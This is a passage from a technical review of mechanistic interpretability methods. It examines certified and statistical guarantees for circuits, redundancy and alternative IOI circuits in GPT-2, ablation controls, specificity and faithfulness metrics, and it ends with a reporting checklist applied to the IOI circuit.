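Circuits made of SAE features also inherit the SAE's reconstruction error. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, computed verified bounds on this error in GPT-2 when synonyms replace words in a sentence. The error was larger in later layers. Training the SAE with the verifier's bounds reduced the bound for layer 6 by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features on the original sentence provably stayed among the strongest when synonyms were substituted.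 They had to build a separate region of activations at each layer because verifiers can't yet track a set of inputs through the whole model.

### Statistical guarantees

Statistical methods need only repeated runs of the model or the search algorithm, so they can handle much larger networks. They also provide different kinds of guarantees.

Anani and colleagues study whether a discovered circuit would stay the same if the dataset changed slightly. Their method runs a search algorithm on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keeps the components that appear in nearly all the resulting circuits. In the standard setting for images, each example is left out of a run with probability 0.6, and a component must appear in more than 95% of runs. Any one example is present in only 40% of runs, so adding, removing or swapping one can change at most 40% of the results, and the component would still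 appear in more than 55% of runs. With two changes the bound falls to 31%, so the guarantee covers only one. With larger datasets, each run can leave out a larger share of the examples, and the guarantee can then cover up to 59 changes.

The paper's theorem, that the certified circuit itself stays the same, is too strong. Suppose the search always includes a channel unless one particular image is present. Before that image is added, the channel appears in every run. Afterwards it appears in 60% of runs, which is still a majority but below the 95% threshold, so the channel is no longer in the circuit.

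The voting still helps in practice. For IOI on GPT-2 small, it reached perfect accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, while ordinary EAP-IG needed 30%. On ImageNet, circuits found with voting in ResNet-101 classified their own class correctly 95% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. Stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness, though, since a circuit that does so much better than the full network isn't a faithful copy of it.

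*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a guarantee about a circuit's average faithfulness over a stated distribution of prompts. For IOI, the faithfulness score is the share of the logit difference that is restored when the circuit's heads take their clean values in a corrupted run, clipped to between 0 and 1. An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance, so a researcher who keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good will be overconfident.

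Asiaee's method gives a 95% confidence range for the average score that remains valid whenever the researcher stops collecting scores. For each possible average m, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against m at odds that would be fair if m were correct. If m is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method discards every m for which the gambler reaches 20 units, and the remaining values form the confidence range.

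This method needed 102 samples to show that a 13-head IOI circuit has an average recovery of at least 0.90, and 357 to show at least 0.95. A simpler bound needed 1,875 samples to show 0.90. A three-head circuit also passed 0.90, after 110 samples, so the certificate does little to show which heads belong in the circuit. A circuit with an average recovery of 0.95 could also fail completely on 5% of prompts.

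The result also depends heavily on the intervention. In an MNIST network with half of one layer's units removed, the test swapped each remaining unit's value, with a fixed probability, for its value on another image. Agreement with the original network was 0.99 when that probability was 0.1 and 0.69 when it was 0.5.

Even a precise estimate can rank the wrong circuit higher. In one group of tests in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, the circuit with the better KL divergence did worse on held-out data in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on which search method found both circuits.

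## Redundancy: several circuits for one behaviour

A network can have several parts that each support the same behaviour, so a circuit that passes every test may be one of many. The simplest case is the OR network from the first section, where either neuron A or neuron B is enough to switch on neuron C. Single-unit patching and gradients give both A and B a score of zero. Greedy removal keeps whichever it tests last, so reversing the order gives a different circuit that is just as faithful.

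Partitions can also hide redundancy. Suppose A, B and C are in separate modules. B can still switch C on when A's module is ablated, and A can when B's module is ablated. A's and B's modules each look dispensable, although removing both stops the behaviour. Partitioning a weight graph can easily separate A and B, because neurons in the same layer have no edge between them. A graph based on activity is more likely to keep them together, since they are active on the same inputs.

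Ablating pairs of units would reveal that A and B can replace each other, but a behaviour with three copies would require ablating triples. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Checking whether a behaviour survives the removal of any k units is the robustness problem, which is hard in the worst case.

Joint ablations are also easy to misread. In the OR network, removing either neuron alone does no damage, but removing both does, so the joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate damages. In an AND network, removing either neuron does all the damage, so the joint damage is less than the sum. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports ablations of SAE features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Removing two related features had about 74% of the sum of their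 separate effects, and removing three had 59%. Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy, but it looks more like the AND network. It could also come from effects that level off as the damage grows.

### Backups, parallel units and arbitrary choices

A search can return different circuits for several reasons, and they have different implications for how the network works.

Some units are backups that take over only after others are damaged. In the IOI circuit, "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated these heads, other heads that had been largely inactive began copying the name. McGrath and colleagues reported similar self-repair in 2023 and called it the hydra effect. Self-repair can make an ablated head seem less important than it is in normal operation.

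Other units work in parallel all the time. In the OR network, B has the same value whether or not A is present. A researcher can distinguish parallel units from backups by measuring one unit's contribution before and after ablating the other. A backup's contribution rises, while a parallel unit's stays about the same.

The search method can also make arbitrary choices. If two edges have effects close to the threshold, the order of testing or the choice of prompts may decide which one stays. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on IOI with the same threshold, changing only the order in which it tested heads within a layer, which is arbitrary because those heads run in parallel. The circuits had 353 edges on average, and 174 edges appeared in every run. EAP was sensitive to the names in the prompts, although using different names doesn't change the task.

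How much the circuits overlap also depends on how precisely the researcher defines the behaviour. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with several random seeds. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 34% when training rewarded matching the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, but by 6.4% when it rewarded only the right answer. Many more circuits can get one answer right than can reproduce the full set of probabilities.

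### Two IOI circuits with little in common

Chen and colleagues also deliberately searched for different circuits. They used DiscoGP to find a standalone IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, then ran it again with an extra penalty for choosing the same edges. This produced the two circuits with 4.1% overlap, which have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96. Random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, mostly grammatical ones, the same method found pairs that overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, with accuracies above 91%. Without the penalty, different random seeds gave pairs that overlapped by 18.5% to 26.4%.

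The circuits differ much less in their nodes (heads and MLPs) than in their edges. The IOI pair has a node overlap of 64.2%, though random selections with the same number of nodes would overlap by about 54%.

The two circuits are also not independent copies like A and B in the OR network. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about the same as guessing between the two names. Yet the remaining network contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. Either the second circuit can't work without the 96 shared edges, or other parts of the remaining network interfere with it. DiscoGP's completeness term encourages this drop in accuracy.

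Twenty searches with the penalty gave circuits with an average of 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 edges, of which only 11 appeared in all 20 circuits. Searches with different seeds but no penalty used 6,560 edges, of which 20 appeared in every circuit. The searches clearly favour some edges over others, because 20 random sets averaging 929 edges would almost certainly have no edge in common and would together cover about 14,300. The favoured edges are also useful, since a core of 11 edges reached over 90% accuracy alone. This weakens Chen and colleagues' interpretation of the small intersections as evidence against a common mechanism.

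### What the three-edge circuit does

Within that core, Chen and colleagues found a three-edge circuit with 86.7% accuracy. Its edges run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the values of head 7 in layer 10 (numbering from 0), and from that head to the output.

Nothing feeds the head's queries or keys, so it spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. This plausibly explains how so small a circuit can work. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the scores of names it attends to. The subject's name appears twice and the indirect object's only once, so evenly spread attention should lower the subject's score more. In the full model, the same head attends mainly to the indirect object and so lowers the right answer's score. If this explanation is correct, the circuit gets the right answer by a method that the full model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues argue that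 their alternative circuits are all active in normal operation, but a circuit's success with everything else set to zero can't establish that.

In their ablations, removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. It isn't clear why removing a second edge lowers accuracy so much, since the edges form a single path and removing one already blocks it.

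With all three edges forbidden, DiscoGP found no circuit above 80% accuracy for IOI as a whole, but it found accurate circuits for each of the task's two name orders separately. So no single edge is essential, though a circuit that handles both name orders may need at least one of the three.

### The theorem on non-uniqueness

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why low-overlap circuits should exist. It treats the model as approximately linear, so that each edge contributes a fixed amount to the logits on each prompt and a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. It also uses the fact that the top token stays the same if its logit leads by at least γ and every logit changes by less than γ/2. The theorem assumes, without proving it, that there are two low-overlap sets of edges with almost equal total contributions, and concludes that these sets give two faithful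 circuits.

The proof tries to supply them by counting. It rounds each circuit's total contributions to a grid with spacing δ. If there are more circuits than grid cells, at least two circuits must fall in the same cell, and if there are enough more, two of them must also have low overlap. For circuits of s edges that each contribute at most B to any logit, the number of cells is at most

K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D,

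where D is the number of prompts times the number of logits recorded for each.

This bound grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The proof uses one removable edge for each head and MLP, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. The bound is at least 2^D, and with two logits per prompt, D reaches 156 at 78 prompts, so the counting argument fails. Low-overlap circuits might still exist, but the proof doesn't establish that they do for a realistic set of prompts.

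Being in the same cell also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and both could be wrong in the same way. Concluding that they agree with the full model requires a separate assumption that pruning changes the logits very little. That assumption, like the linear approximation, is doubtful when a search sets 97% of the edges to zero. The case for several low-overlap circuits therefore depends on the experiments.

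### Listing every explanation

In a small enough network, researchers can check every possible circuit. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a small MLP trained to compute the XOR of two inputs. They ran every circuit as a standalone network and looked for ways to interpret the successful ones as logic gates. They also worked in the opposite direction, listing formulas for XOR, such as "x or y, but not both" and "x without y, or y without x", and searching for parts of the network that matched each formula's intermediate steps.

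Neither approach gave a unique answer. Several circuits made no errors, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several formulas matched the same network. The explanation is then not identifiable, meaning the evidence fits more than one answer. Part of the ambiguity comes from choosing what a neuron's values stand for. If a high output means 0 instead of 1, an OR gate becomes a NOR gate. So even a proof that a network has only one circuit might not establish which algorithm it implements.

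### Ablating every subset of a group

Researchers can also run exhaustive tests in large language models if they first narrow the search to a few neurons. Shilov and colleagues did this for the six neurons that favour vowels after "an" in Llama-3.1 8B. On 100 prompts, they zeroed all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, except the always-on ones, and then tried all 64 subsets of the six. The table shows how far the predictions moved from the original ones.

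| Neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
| --- | --- |
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron produces most of the behaviour on its own, yet removing it from the full group has almost no effect. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", because the neurons contribute unequally but can partly replace one another. Removing all six together causes far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one separately, as in the OR network.

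A different partition could have hidden the behaviour. No pair of the six neurons does enough damage in this experiment to reach the 0.7 that the study's necessity test requires. If Leiden had split the neurons into three pairs, each pair would probably have failed the test, and the study would have missed one of its clearest results.

Other groups have much less redundancy. In a group that copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

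*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested which neurons are enough to change an answer. It built on a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons made a model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Yavuz used three models of one to two billion parameters and two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and patched all 4,096 subsets of them with their values from the first step ("Who is the main character?"). A subset succeeded if patching it made the model prefer the first step's answer, "Simba", to the correct one.

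Patching all 12 neurons succeeded in 28 of 32 cases, where a case is one question on one model. A smaller subset was often enough. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest successful subset had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each succeeded.

If patching either of two such subsets makes the model abandon the correct answer, "Scar", then the model needs both to keep giving that answer, so they are not alternative circuits for it. Patching different subsets can cause the same error, which is a good reason not to call any one of them "the" neurons responsible.

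The result also depends on the model's confidence. Non-overlapping subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer's logit led by less than 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data and describes the finding as exploratory, but simple arithmetic would predict it. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so two separate subsets could both overturn the lead only if the whole group's effect was at least about twice the lead. The whole group's median effect was between 1.5 and 1.9 times the lead. A group may therefore look redundant simply because the answer was easy to change.

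### Different circuits, one mechanism

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that circuits can differ even when the underlying computation is the same. In their main task, the model must copy a word. It sees five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and should predict the target. They ran ACDC separately on words from four frequency ranges and on a mixture, using three fresh sets of examples for each. This gave 75 circuits across five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

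In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits appears even when word frequency stays the same. Circuits for the same frequency range have an average overlap of 39%, compared with 37% for circuits for different ranges. The low overlap between ranges is therefore weak evidence that circuits specialise by word frequency.

The researchers then tested the edges that appeared in only one of the five conditions. These edges have zero accuracy alone. Adding them to the edges common to all five conditions improves accuracy in the condition they came from, but the gain in the other conditions is 81% to 97% as large. Adding random edges gives only a small improvement. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three conditions close at least 99% of the performance gap between the edges common to all five and the full circuits.

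Another test swapped internal values between prompts with common and rare words. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in value at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same frequency range. This is weaker evidence if the swap happens late in the network, where the residual stream at the last token already contains the answer, however the model computed it. The overall conclusion is more convincing because of a control experiment. The researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components, and showed that their analysis could detect the difference.

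The circuits seem to differ mainly in which edges they keep between similar components. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions retain only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Restoring every outgoing edge from the same components raises accuracy by 85 percentage points. Different edges may therefore be alternative routes for the same information.

This is good evidence that ACDC's choices can be arbitrary, but it doesn't show whether the IOI circuits share a mechanism. Chen and colleagues required their circuits to work with everything else set to zero, and they made the search favour circuits that differed from each other. Such a search may find new ways to get the answer, as the three-edge circuit suggests. Combining edges from different IOI circuits and swapping values between the circuits would help to test whether the mechanism is shared.

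### A search that found no backup

Some repeated searches find largely the same circuit rather than an alternative. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four models choose between animate and inanimate nouns. After "The bridge was inspected by the", the next word is probably a person, while after "The bridge was flooded by the", it is probably a thing or an event. Using EAP-IG, they found circuits with at least 85% faithfulness. Repeating the search on different samples of prompts gave circuits with overlaps between 0.8 and 1.0.

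To look for a backup, Punzo and colleagues removed each circuit and ran EAP-IG on what was left. The best new circuit had a faithfulness of 0.0004. Removing only the 20 highest-ranked edges was almost as damaging, with the best new circuits reaching a faithfulness between 0.016 and 0.056. No other set of 20 edges they tested did comparable damage. They note that these results don't exclude redundancy spread over many components, or a backup that a different search objective would find.

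With the 20 edges removed, the entire rest of the model has a faithfulness of only 0.014 to 0.056, so a weak search isn't the main reason for these low scores. But the highest-scoring edges include the one from the input to the first MLP. If several routes start there, cutting it disables them all, just as cutting a shared input to A and B would hide that either neuron is enough. The removed edges also carry values from the opposite prompt, and this wrong information could outweigh a working copy of the circuit elsewhere. A better test for parallel routes would leave the early edges intact and replace the values on later ones with averages over both kinds of prompt.

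## Testing and wording a claim about a module or circuit

Calling something "the circuit for" a behaviour implies that it produces the behaviour, that the network needs it, and that nothing else would produce the behaviour. Each of these claims needs its own test. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. Readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. This count is rough because it depends on how strongly one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates".

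### Five claims

| Claim | Test that supports it | Common test that doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This part is sufficient on these inputs | Keep it, replace everything else, and compare with the model on each of a new set of prompts | Removing the part and finding damage |
| It is necessary in the intact network | Remove only this part, and compare with removing similar parts | Showing that it is sufficient |
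| It is the smallest | Check every smaller candidate, or prove a lower bound on size | Removing one unit or edge at a time |
| It is the only one | Check every candidate; a failed search for alternatives is weaker evidence | Finding the same circuit in repeated runs |
| It is specific to this behaviour | Remove it and test other behaviours; replace its values with those from similar inputs | Doing more damage than random units |

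The first two claims are independent, as the AND and OR networks in the first section showed.

Calling a circuit "the only one" should mean that it is the only working circuit with no unnecessary parts, since adding an idle unit to a working circuit usually gives another working circuit. If adding parts never breaks a working circuit, this claim implies the three above it. Every working circuit must then contain this one, so it is the smallest, and removing any one of its parts makes the network fail. The claim is rarely justified. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite a case in which two teams gave apparently valid but incompatible explanations of the same model.

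Specificity doesn't follow from any of the other claims. Even if each task has only one circuit, the first MLP in a language model could belong to all of those circuits.

A module also has to interact weakly with the rest of the network. An n-cut well below that of the same network with shuffled weights is evidence of this. Showing that a module has a function requires the same tests as for a circuit.

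### Twelve neurons that passed the usual checks

Yavuz's first experiment shows how a convincing ablation can mislead, in this case by suggesting that 12 neurons help a model recall capital cities. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered ten questions about capitals, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz chose the 12 neurons from two layers, based on how much zeroing them would reduce the right answer's lead over the wrong one. Zeroing all 12 at the last token cut the lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Zeroing the chosen neurons also cut the lead by 24% on ten new questions.

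But when Yavuz gave the neurons the values they take on other capital questions, the lead changed by 1% or less. The neurons' values barely vary between questions, so they can't determine which city the model names. Their typical size is 2.53, and their typical distance from their average on the other questions is only 0.12. If a neuron has the value 2.5 on the Paris question and 2.6 on another, and the lead changes in proportion to the neuron's value, then zeroing the neuron has 25 times the effect of swapping in the other value.

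The random-neuron control did not reveal this because it only tests whether zeroing a random 12 neurons in these layers would do as much damage. Most neurons contribute little to the answer, so zeroing a random 12 does little damage, whether or not the selected 12 carry information about the question. Choosing neurons by the effect of zeroing them made the problem worse, because it favours neurons with large, steady outputs.

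A content-matched control takes the replacement values from other inputs of the same kind, so it keeps each neuron in its normal range and changes only what is particular to the input. However, it can't detect a neuron the model needs if its value is the same on every input. Together, the two results show that the model needs these neurons to have roughly their usual values, but they give no evidence that the neurons carry information about the particular question. The strongest neuron stayed the strongest when Yavuz swapped the two options, so it doesn't just favour one letter. It may support something all the questions require, such as choosing between two options.

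In Yavuz's second experiment, which used two-step questions, the same control gave a mixed result. Values from an unrelated two-step question cut the lead by about 90%, roughly half the reduction caused by values from the matching first-step question. About half of the effect could therefore be disruption that doesn't depend on the intermediate answer.

### Is the circuit specific to the behaviour?

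A component can be important and contain readable information about a task without carrying the instruction to perform it. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) examined five attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that matter for adding and subtracting clock times. Removing them lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. Restoring the most important head's normal values on the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage caused by removing that head.

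If these heads carry the instruction to add, copying their values from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. The copying raised the log probability of the first prompt's answer by 1.209, but the increase was 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The heads therefore seem to have transferred general context rather than the instruction. The instruction could still be in heads that Quirke didn't test. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

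Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured specificity on a larger scale. They used five models with two to four billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, colour questions and two sets of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these per-example circuits. They then measured:

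- **Consistency:** the average share of a per-example circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
- **Necessity:** the extra accuracy lost by zeroing the task's circuit instead of a random set with the same number and types of units, divided by the model's normal accuracy.
- **Specificity gap:** the accuracy lost by zeroing the task's own circuit, minus the average lost by zeroing the other five tasks' circuits.

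| Measure and attribution method | Heads and whole MLPs | Single neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency, EAP-IG (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency, RelP (median) | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Removing a circuit made of heads and MLPs usually did more damage than removing a random set, so these circuits would pass an ordinary necessity test. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six EAP-IG circuits share 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. The attribution method therefore affected which components were in the circuit more than the task did.

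The small gap for heads and MLPs could partly be a floor effect. If zeroing the shared MLPs ruins every task, removing the remaining components can't reveal any specificity. Li and Subramani also removed only the components in one task's circuit but not another's, which avoids this problem. Addition was the only task with clear specificity, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%.

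Neuron circuits, by contrast, are specific, but few of their neurons recur from one example to the next at any circuit size from 1% to 30% of the neurons. IOI was an exception to this specificity, since removing its neuron circuit left accuracy on IOI unchanged. In a smaller test on Gemma-2-2B, SAE features behaved much like neurons.

Removing units can give quite direct evidence that part of a network is specific to one kind of task. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step in simple logical proofs, some using one rule and others combining several. In a sparse model, they removed the units that belonged to the circuits for combined rules but not to those for the separate rules. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task, while accuracy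 on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher.

### Comparing two circuits

Sheng and Fu also show that a small detail of the code can change whether two networks appear to share a circuit. They compared an ordinary version of their transformer with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. In each network they selected the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit, and the two sets had an average overlap of 0.666.

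However, many heads had equal numbers of connections, and the code broke ties by taking the head that came first in the list. Because the list has the same order for both networks, this rule tends to pick the same heads in both. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected by chance.

An overlap between sets is hard to interpret without a random baseline, because even a high overlap can be close to chance when the sets are large compared with the number of candidates. Repeated searches on the same network gave overlaps of 0.78 to 0.80, but random sets of the same sizes overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

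The test also has to match what the claim describes. If a circuit is a list of edges, the test should keep only those edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that restoring the other outgoing edges of the circuit's components can greatly inflate its accuracy.

### What a faithfulness score depends on

In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* retested the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues with small changes to the method. The original test replaced whole heads with averages at specified tokens and gave a score of 87%. Replacing edges instead gave a median well above 100%, while replacing values at every token lowered the score.

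The result also depended on whether averaging came before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit recovers 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

Some of these choices change what is being tested. The same study used a tiny hand-built transformer that computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zeroing this edge breaks the computation, but patching it from another input changes nothing, so the correct circuit includes the edge when the test is zeroing but not when it is patching. Yavuz's 12 neurons show the same effect in a trained model.

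Two years later, the choice of replacement values still has a large effect. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored the hand-built IOI circuit at 0.956 with averages and 0.644 with patched values. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* edited known circuits to make pairs of equal size, then checked whether KL divergence gave the better score to the circuit that did better on new prompts. On the task of completing a range of years, the worse circuit got the better score in 4.4% of pairs with patched values and 53.4% with zeros. The test on new prompts also used patched values, which gives them an advantage. But when the study compared the known IOI circuit with edited versions, zeros led to the wrong choice in only 3.9% of pairs, compared with 33.9% for averages.

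The sensible response is to report several kinds of replacement, as the toolkit *CircuitKIT* does. *CircuitKIT* also checks whether a circuit reappears when the data are resampled, and whether its score holds under paraphrases that keep the answer the same. It helps to check that the circuit works on the original task before trying harder variants. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), 17 of 59 EAP circuits scored below 0.3 on the same kind of data used to find them.

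An average score can also hide which of the model's answers a circuit reproduces. Zhang and colleagues found that the hand-built IOI circuit, tested with mean ablation, makes the same choice as GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts the model answers correctly, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Three automatically discovered circuits reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors. The model made 225 errors on one set of 26,000 prompts, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with it on more than 99% of them without reproducing any of its errors.

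The gap for IOI remained when Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with equally narrow leads. So it doesn't arise only because errors tend to have narrow leads, which a small disturbance could reverse. Adding 63 head-and-position pairs to the circuit raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit therefore leaves out computations that help decide the model's answer.

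### Statistical tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into formal tests. Three of them are strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model should outscore each other about equally often.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
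- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

Two hand-compiled transformers with known circuits passed all three tests. A circuit for copying repeated patterns passed the last two, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The IOI circuit and the circuit for year ranges passed none. About 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the year-range circuit's edges could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

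Passing either of the first two tests means only that the test found no difference, which is more likely with few prompts. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also doesn't depend on the size of the differences, so a circuit that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass.

Two less strict tests compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, and removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. But replacing the IOI circuit with patched values did more damage than replacing the entire model with them, so damage isn't a reliable measure of a circuit's importance.

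Random circuits are also a weak comparison for a circuit chosen as the best of thousands of candidates. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) instead treats the labels within each pair as interchangeable and repeats the whole selection procedure. The real result has to be better than what the same search would find by chance. Passing this test doesn't show that the selected heads are the smallest set or the only one.

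### What to report

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should also state the assumptions behind a causal claim, such as that patching doesn't activate an otherwise dormant route. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They also report finding no such section in 30 papers, but this is weak evidence because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes expressing every claim as nodes, edges, interventions and measured outcomes, so that software can recompute the scores.

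The table lists what a reader needs in order to judge a claim, and applies it to the IOI circuit.

| Item | The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues |
| --- | --- |
| Unit | 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, at specified tokens; all MLPs run normally |
| Edge definition | Connections between heads, but the 87% comes from a test of whole heads |
| Inputs | Sentences from 15 templates, with the names in either order |
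| Replacement values | Averages over sentences with three unrelated names |
| Metric | Ratio of average logit differences: 87% |
| Threshold and seeds | None from a search algorithm, since the researchers built the circuit by hand |
| Random control | More faithful than much larger random circuits |
| Content-matched controls | The averages preserve the grammar; in the larger GPT-2 Medium, 78% of the IOI circuit's heads also serve a task about coloured objects |
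| Search for alternatives | Later work found other accurate circuits that share few edges |
| Exact guarantee | None; the score is an average over sampled sentences |

Wang and colleagues presented this circuit as an explanation of how GPT-2 small performs the task. The evidence supports a narrower claim:

*On sentences from 15 templates, 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small recover 87% of the model's average logit difference between the two names, when all MLPs run normally and the other heads are fixed at their averages over three-name sentences. The heads reproduce nearly all of the model's correct choices but only about 15% of its errors. They form one circuit for this task, with some edges it can do without, and nobody has shown that it is the smallest, the only one or specific to this task.*
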